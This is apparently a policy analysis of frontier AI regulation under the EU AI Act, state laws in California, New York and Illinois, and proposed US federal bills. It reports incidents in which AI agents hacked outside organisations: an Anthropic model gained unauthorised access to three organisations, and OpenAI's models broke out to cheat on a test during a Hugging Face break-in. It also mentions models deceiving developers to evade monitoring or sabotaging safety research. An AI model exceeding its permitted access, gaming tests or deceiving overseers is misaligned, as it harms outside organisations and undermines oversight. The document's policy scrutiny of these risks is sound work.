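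A signatory like OpenAI should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It is less clear whether the Act itself required a report, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu concludes that the Act's duties may not apply to an unreleased model that its developer is still testing, however dangerous it is.

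There are good counterarguments. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. The exclusion also does not cover a model that is already on the market, even if the developer is testing it when something goes wrong. And the Act's recitals exempt purely internal use only where it does not affect people's rights, and a break-in at another company could well affect them.

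None of these arguments fully closes the gap. A developer could keep its most capable model inside the company for a year, use it for research and never place it on the EU market. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks during development, including the risk that a model escapes, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach. If the Commission's lawyers cannot successfully defend the wider reading, EU lawmakers would have to amend the definition.

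### Enforcement since August

In late August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, which included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one into safety and the other into copyright and transparency. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

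The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall the models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

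*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In the Anthropic case, a recent model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

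By early December the Commission had not publicly gone beyond requests and warnings. Four months is too short a time to call that a failure, since the Commission took 19 months to fine Temu under the Digital Services Act.

### Are the rules too heavy, or do developers grade themselves?

Meta complains that the Code adds burdens the Act does not contain. EU lawmakers have conceded something similar about the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they accepted that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected" and blamed delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. Frontier developers have had a finished code since July 2025, so the admission has little bearing on them.

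By a rough estimate, the testing itself seems affordable. If Heron's developer assigned five people to each of the four fixed risks for 20 working days, at $2,000 per person per day, the testing would cost $800,000. The total would be $1.6 million if outside evaluators also did the same amount of work.

| Cost of the training run | Testing as a share of that cost |
|---|---|
| $14 million (just at the threshold) | 11% |
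| $58 million (Heron) | 3% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |

These figures exclude security, which may cost far more. Under the Code, developers should protect unreleased models against at least a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer with valuable weights has its own reasons to pay for that protection. The complaint that the rules are burdensome is therefore strongest for small companies just over the threshold. The Code lets them file less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, and raising the threshold would exempt many of them.

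The opposite complaint, that developers grade themselves, is harder to answer. Suppose a second developer has a model that breaks into 60% of the same test networks. The model could not be released under Heron's tiers, but if the second developer had set its own top tier at 80%, it could release the model with filters and still follow its framework. Both companies would have measurable tiers, written justifications and outside test results, but they would be accepting very different risks.

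Developers' choices would not be final, however. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate" and developers to justify them, and the Commission can run its own tests and demand changes. The Temu case shows that the Commission can punish a poor assessment even when the law sets no acceptance criterion. But it would need expert judgement to show that 80% was too high, and the developer could challenge that judgement in court.

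The AI Office could reduce the problem of self-grading without a new law. It receives the full framework of every developer that signed the safety chapter, so it can see which developer has set the most cautious limit for each risk. It could publish those limits without naming the companies, and expect every other developer to match them or explain why a higher limit is safe.

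## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. As in the EU, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But none of the state laws gives officials the power to test a model themselves or demand its recall, both of which the European Commission can do.

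### How a duty to prevent harm became a duty to disclose

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similarly severe harm. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. One of its most controversial provisions was a "kill switch" for shutting down a model and its copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and could give the public false confidence.

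Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, that emphasised transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then steered a lighter bill, SB 53, through the legislature. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first law of its kind in the country.

New York's legislation changed in the same way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after she and lawmakers agreed on changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act copies much of SB 53 word for word.

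Hochul's complaint has some merit, because under an "unreasonable risk" standard developers must guess how a court will judge a risk that nobody can measure. Britain's ALARP test is just as open-ended, but decades of guidance and accepted good practice have clarified what it requires. The two states could have started to build something similar for AI, but instead they required companies to disclose what most leading developers already wrote voluntarily. CSIS observes that the most burdensome state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

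### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, so it would not cover the hypothetical Heron. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer that trained a model above the compute threshold would have a few lighter duties, such as reporting incidents, but the act's penalty clause does not cover it.

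The act is about "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
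- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. A gang that closely directed a model through an attack on hospitals would arguably be providing human oversight, so the second item would not cover the attack. A thousand separate attacks that each did $2 million of damage would do $2 billion in total, but none would come near the limit for a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice covers both cases under cyber offence. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, which should make the law easier to defend against a free speech challenge.

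A large developer has four main duties.

1. **Publish a framework and comply with it.** The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and internal deployment. The developer reviews it at least once a year.
2. **Report on each new model.** By the time of release, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The same applies to a substantially modified model.
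3. **Report on internal deployment.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
4. **Report critical safety incidents.** It has 15 days from discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

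The third duty makes clear that California's law covers models a developer has not released, while EU lawyers still dispute whether EU law does. But the state receives only a summary of whatever assessment the developer chose to make, and the act gives officials no power to inspect the model.

The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. This protection matters more than it would in aviation or offshore oil, because no state official routinely examines the developer's work.

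The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. All three states use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but New York and Illinois have stricter deadlines and penalties than California.

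| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

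Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's frontier AI rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names the company, its main owners and people the state can contact. The statement registers the company rather than its models and contains no safety data. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

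The office can also adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as disclosures after an incident. It could therefore make the published assessments easier to compare, for example by requiring every developer to report test results in the same format. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the Illinois audits start a year after the rest of the law because they begin together with the duty to have a framework.

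The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must show auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the findings. Auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

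These audits would show whether a developer does what it has promised, which outsiders can't tell from published documents. But a developer that set itself a very loose limit and stayed under it would also get a clean audit report, because the audits would not assess whether the promise was good enough.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois could change this fairly easily. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and it could use the same charge to pay auditors that the state assigns.

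### A reason to promise less

SB 53 does not tell a developer what its framework must promise, only which subjects it must describe. Consider two ways of writing about the same danger:

- "If a model breaks into more than half of our test networks, we will not release it."
- "If a model shows significant cyber capabilities, we may consider additional safeguards as appropriate."

A developer that releases a model with a 60% success rate has broken the first promise, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove a breach of the second. Both promises probably satisfy the law, since both describe the developer's approach, and a cautious company lawyer would prefer the second. Making companies' promises legally binding can therefore lead them to promise less.

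The size of the penalty complicates this argument. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue, delaying its release by a week would cost about $19 million, 19 times the maximum penalty for one violation. If only the penalty mattered, the developer could make a strict promise and break it for less than the delay would cost. Bad publicity and the internal documents that could come out in a lawsuit are probably stronger reasons to avoid strict promises. A court might also count one careless release as many violations, since the act does not define what counts as a single violation.

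A developer can also weaken a commitment after making it. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, along with a justification. As worded, this seems to let a developer relax a limit, release a model the next day and publish the new limit four weeks later. The ban on misleading statements might prohibit this, but it would be simpler to stop any weaker commitment from taking effect until 30 days after the developer publishes it.

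In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" as its legal document, separate from its existing voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the older policy more comprehensive. Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version in February 2026. A developer with two such documents could argue that only the less comprehensive one is its framework under the law. Having two documents does not show that Anthropic wanted to avoid liability, since a separate document also makes it easier for a regulator to find what the law requires.

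xAI also weakened its commitments, while SB 53 was still a bill. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Given the timing, competition and the model's test results are at least as likely an explanation as legal risk.

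### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk, although the model had reached that level. The safeguards are meant to stop models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

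If that reply succeeds, a developer can decide, on the day it releases a model, what its legal duty means. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

The Hugging Face break-in in July was more serious, but it is a poor fit for SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's models broke out to cheat on a test, and lawyers could argue about whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving OpenAI. A duty to report any unauthorised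 access to another organisation's computers would have been much clearer.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the incident in August. In late September, he announced a subpoena demanding evidence from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

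The suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and accuses it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal ground than SB 53. It covers the danger a company creates for the public, whatever the company has promised, so a vague framework is no defence. If Bonta wins on that ground, California will have enforced a duty to prevent harm, though only after something has gone wrong.

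Bonta also seems to want more than disclosure. He and a state senator have introduced a bill for AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). How California uses its existing law will also matter elsewhere, as Ziosi (2026) emphasises in *Trust but Verify*, particularly since New York and Illinois have adopted much of its wording.

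### What developers' frameworks actually promise

If a law makes companies follow their own frameworks, its strength depends on what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk, such as a number of deaths.

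Each score runs from 0% for a subject missing from the framework to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed every score. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

| Group | Median score | Score with every company's best practices combined |
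|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The right-hand column shows the best score any company achieved on each criterion, so a company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance. At least half of the companies scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, although banks and other industries offer many examples to follow.

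Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged their risks relative to what competitors were doing. If each company accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

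The percentages measure companies' written frameworks rather than their safety. A company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. The scoring also gives a company credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and others could reasonably weight the criteria differently. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

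The study is most useful for comparing frameworks and tracking how they change. It covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version. Scoring later versions in the same way would help show whether companies promised less once their promises became enforceable.

### Can disclosure stop a dangerous release?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. There is a good case for starting with these requirements while legislators do not yet know which safety measures work. SB 53's opening findings state that voluntary reporting has been too inconsistent to inform the government and the public. Disclosure places little burden on the leading developers, and it lets researchers, investors and employees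 compare them. When one company commits to a strict measure, the others have a harder time calling that measure impractical.

Disclosure has also helped outsiders scrutinize AI companies. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. Letting companies describe their own policies should also make the laws easier to defend under the First Amendment.

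But none of the laws contains an acceptance criterion, so a developer can comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model. It could report that its model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, explain that it thinks the benefits outweigh the risk, and release the model the same day. If its framework allowed this and the report was honest, it would have broken none of the three laws. The state would have to use other law, such as a nuisance claim, and would probably do so only after the harm had occurred.

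Public pressure is a weak substitute, because it works best when customers bear the risk. People can avoid a food when they read that it contains an allergen, but someone who might die in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model, and would be no safer for switching to a competitor's. The developer's customers may even prefer a more dangerous model if it is more capable.

The states could strengthen their laws without requiring developers to get a licence. They could require each developer to state a measurable limit for every catastrophic risk and to justify any limit looser than its competitors', as the EU's AI Office could. Developers would still choose the first limits, but they could no longer satisfy the law with phrases like "as appropriate". New York's office could probably use its existing powers to make developers publish the comparison with competitors' limits.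 All three states would need new laws to forbid the release of a model that exceeded its developer's limit, and Congress could override the states before they pass them.

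## The United States government: voluntary review and proposed laws

No federal law requires an American developer to assess the risks of its AI models, and the government reviews a new model before release only if the developer agrees. Three detailed bills in Congress would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. They differ on who should assess the models and whether the developer must wait for the result.

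### Voluntary review

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for up to 30 days of government review before release. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, describes participation as voluntary. A framework for the system followed in August, but the government did not publish it, so outsiders cannot see what developers are expected to do or which results officials would object to.

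Six companies agreed to take further steps in an accord on 29 September, with December and January deadlines for outside auditors, safety controls and board reviews. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, set 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors.

Hashim and colleagues also suggest that releases already need approval in practice, writing that a bill requiring approval would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. They make this remark in passing and give no example of a model that the government held back. The June order is voluntary. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained to the Senate that companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Developers may well wait for the review because they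 want to stay on good terms with officials, but a company that launched without waiting would break no law.

### If a company refuses

An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot create a new duty for a private company unless Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. If a developer refused a review, the government would have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes.

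- It could stop buying from the developer, or exclude it from defence contracts as a security risk.
- It could use export controls to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad.
- It could demand information under the Defense Production Act of 1950, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI did for large training runs.
- The Federal Trade Commission could sue a developer for deception if it publicly promised to follow the accord and then did not.

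Some of these laws could hurt AI developers. A chatbot company with customers worldwide, for example, would take export controls seriously. But none of the laws includes a standard for judging whether a model is safe, and a developer could argue in court that the government was using them for a purpose Congress never intended.

### The bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in in July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A September bill would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils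 bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee set out six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Three bills contain something close to a full system of risk assessment. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists sponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

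All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private assessors licensed by the government.

| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Licensed private assessors | Licensed private assessors | Licensed private assessors | Government evaluators inside the company |
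| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Congress sets a general test, which the assessor applies | No binding federal standard | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | The government, through safety standards |
| Approval before release | No | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet the standards |
| Power to block | Temporary emergency orders | Yes | Refusal of approval | Blocking a release, and emergency orders |
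| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Kept | Kept | Kept |

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control the next Congress. The current bills are therefore best read as proposals for next year's negotiations.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

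| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, report on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

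A company has to pass both financial tests to reach a tier. A start-up that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money but earned only $30 million would stay at the bottom. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish a report on the model either. A laboratory that sells nothing while it uses AI to build better AI would fit this description, and it could be among the most dangerous developers. The regulator could not fix this, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

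Registration would work much as it does in New York, and the register would again list companies rather than models. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

The duty to report incidents is clearer than California's. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even without proof of harm or deception, so a developer would find it much harder to argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face fell outside the definition.

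### What the private assessor would do

A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. A very large developer's licensed assessor has the more important job of judging whether the framework and the company's risk management in practice are good enough. The assessor may see unredacted documents and internal systems, and its work covers internal use as well as released models.

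The assessor must report at least every six months. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the assessor what it will do about any recommendations. The assessor has another week to say whether that is enough, and the regulator receives the developer's full response within 30 days.

The bill doesn't make clear what happens if the developer rejects the advice. It penalises a developer for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or answer its report, but sets no express penalty for leaving a weakness uncorrected. When a developer must correct a weakness would depend on rules that the bill leaves the regulator to write.

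The developer would choose its own assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Illinois. To counter this, the bill lets the regulator order extra assessments to check the findings and requires it to revoke the licence of an assessor that passes models with inadequate safeguards. But people hurt in a catastrophe could not sue the assessor unless they proved wilful misconduct. Few firms could get insurance for this work without some protection from lawsuits, but this much protection removes one of their reasons to be careful.

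King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date because it licenses assessors instead of fixing technical standards in law. Methods change too fast for Congress to write them into a statute, but a regulator could issue standards and revise them every year. Flexibility alone is therefore not a reason to leave the judgement to private firms.

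### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

Unlike the EU's AI Act and the state laws, the July text contains an acceptance criterion. Under this criterion, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $10 billion if each life counts as $10 million. The benefits are twice the expected harm, so the model passes.

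Suppose that a new filter costing $100 million a year would cut the chance of the attack by 90%. It would avert 900 expected deaths, valued at $9 billion. Britain's ALARP test would make the filter compulsory, because it costs far less than the harm it would avert. The FRONTIER test would not, because the model has already passed without the filter. The FRONTIER test therefore allows more avoidable danger from more useful models.

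Congress could fix this by adding the ALARP test as a second condition. Even without a reliable probability estimate, an assessor could often tell that an obvious safeguard was missing.

### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

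The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes two stages of orders. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it. Anyone who disobeys an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could bring up to ten years in prison.

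The schedule is very tight. After a provisional order arrives, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has only five days after the decision to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can put the model back on sale. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, or a final order unless a provisional one is in force, so the government would have lost its power over a danger it had already identified. It would be safer to keep the provisional order in force until a week after the decision, however long the decision took.

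The July text would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised commands but leave no fallback if the emergency procedure fails. Oddly, officials could still use export controls or other laws against a model for less serious reasons.

### One model under three bills

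Osprey is a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its developer has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in three years, which makes the developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Tests suggest Osprey could help a novice make a dangerous virus, though its filters usually prevent this. The developer is ready to release Osprey on 1 June 2028. Suppose Congress had passed one of the three bills on 1 March 2027.

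Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would have had a published framework since March 2028. It would publish a report on Osprey and release the model the same day, and no assessor would have to look at it first. The regulator has 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to write the rules for licensing assessors. If it granted the first licence three months later, the developer would have until 28 November 2028 to hire an assessor. The assessor's first report could come as late as May 2029, when Osprey would have been on sale for almost a year.

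Once the MONITOR Act's licensing system was in force, Osprey would have to wait. The inconclusive result on the virus would count against the developer, which would need to persuade the regulator that the filters were good enough.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earliest. Government evaluators working inside the company would test Osprey before staff could use it and again before release. Osprey would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of the draft takes effect 18 months after it becomes law, in this case on 1 September 2028. The developer could release Osprey three months before then, and only an emergency order could stop it. Hashim and colleagues, who regard SAFE as the strongest of the three, call this delay its biggest problem. A known starting date could also encourage developers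 to rush their releases.

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would give them another reason to be careful. If Osprey broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital could make the developer pay. Liability would work even if the regulator was short of staff, though no company could pay for all the damage from a pandemic.

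### Limits on the speed of development

SAFE would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, a power that has no close equivalent in the older industries. CAISI could require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

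A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. CAISI could, for example, bar AI agents from using more than a tenth of a company's research computing without human approval, and check compliance against the company's records. To enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI and the company would first have to agree on how to measure them.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace this kind of development.

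### What the developers want

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and argued that Congress should require independent monitors inside all of them. The companies' own proposals vary widely in strength.

A June blueprint, apparently from OpenAI, would combine a federal check before release with private assessors and liability for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint states liability as a single principle, even though the other duties depend on liability for their force. Somebody would still have to write a liability standard that a court could apply.

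Anthropic also published a policy framework in June and later circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, which leaked in October. The draft would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The second criticism could also apply to the July FRONTIER Act, which uses the same thresholds, requires the risk to be imminent, and rules out the use of other federal powers in such a case. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act also provides for outside assessment before an emergency arises.

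A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Anthropic now supports this plan, lawmakers have little reason to start from the company's October draft.

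### Who has the staff to do it?

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the effectiveness of required government review would depend on whether CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A team that takes 30 days to review each model can review 12 a year. If five developers each release three major models a year, one team can't review all 15. Two teams could if the releases were evenly spread, but companies often launch models in response to a rival's launch. If three models arrived in the same week, one would have to wait. Under the voluntary system, its developer could release it after 30 days even if nobody had examined it. A binding law with a fixed deadline would repeat the mistake of the 1938 drug act, which let companies sell a new drug if the regulator didn't act in time.

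An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. If half of each year's money paid for specialists at $400,000 each, CAISI could employ 125 of them, over three times as many people as the EU unit that evaluates models. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The July FRONTIER Act specifies no sum, and it charges developers fees only to cover the cost of the register.

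Supporters of private assessors see them as a way around the shortage. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article from Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organizations, complains that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. That is true, but government testing would also solve this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that private assessors would have to be built from nothing, and that the government might do the job faster and more independently because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

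The government option looks feasible for so few companies. Placing six evaluators in each of five laboratories would take 30 people. The government would also need staff to analyse their results and to replace them regularly, because someone who works inside a company for years may start to adopt its views. Private assessors make more sense if the number of frontier developers grows, or if the government cannot pay enough to recruit evaluators.

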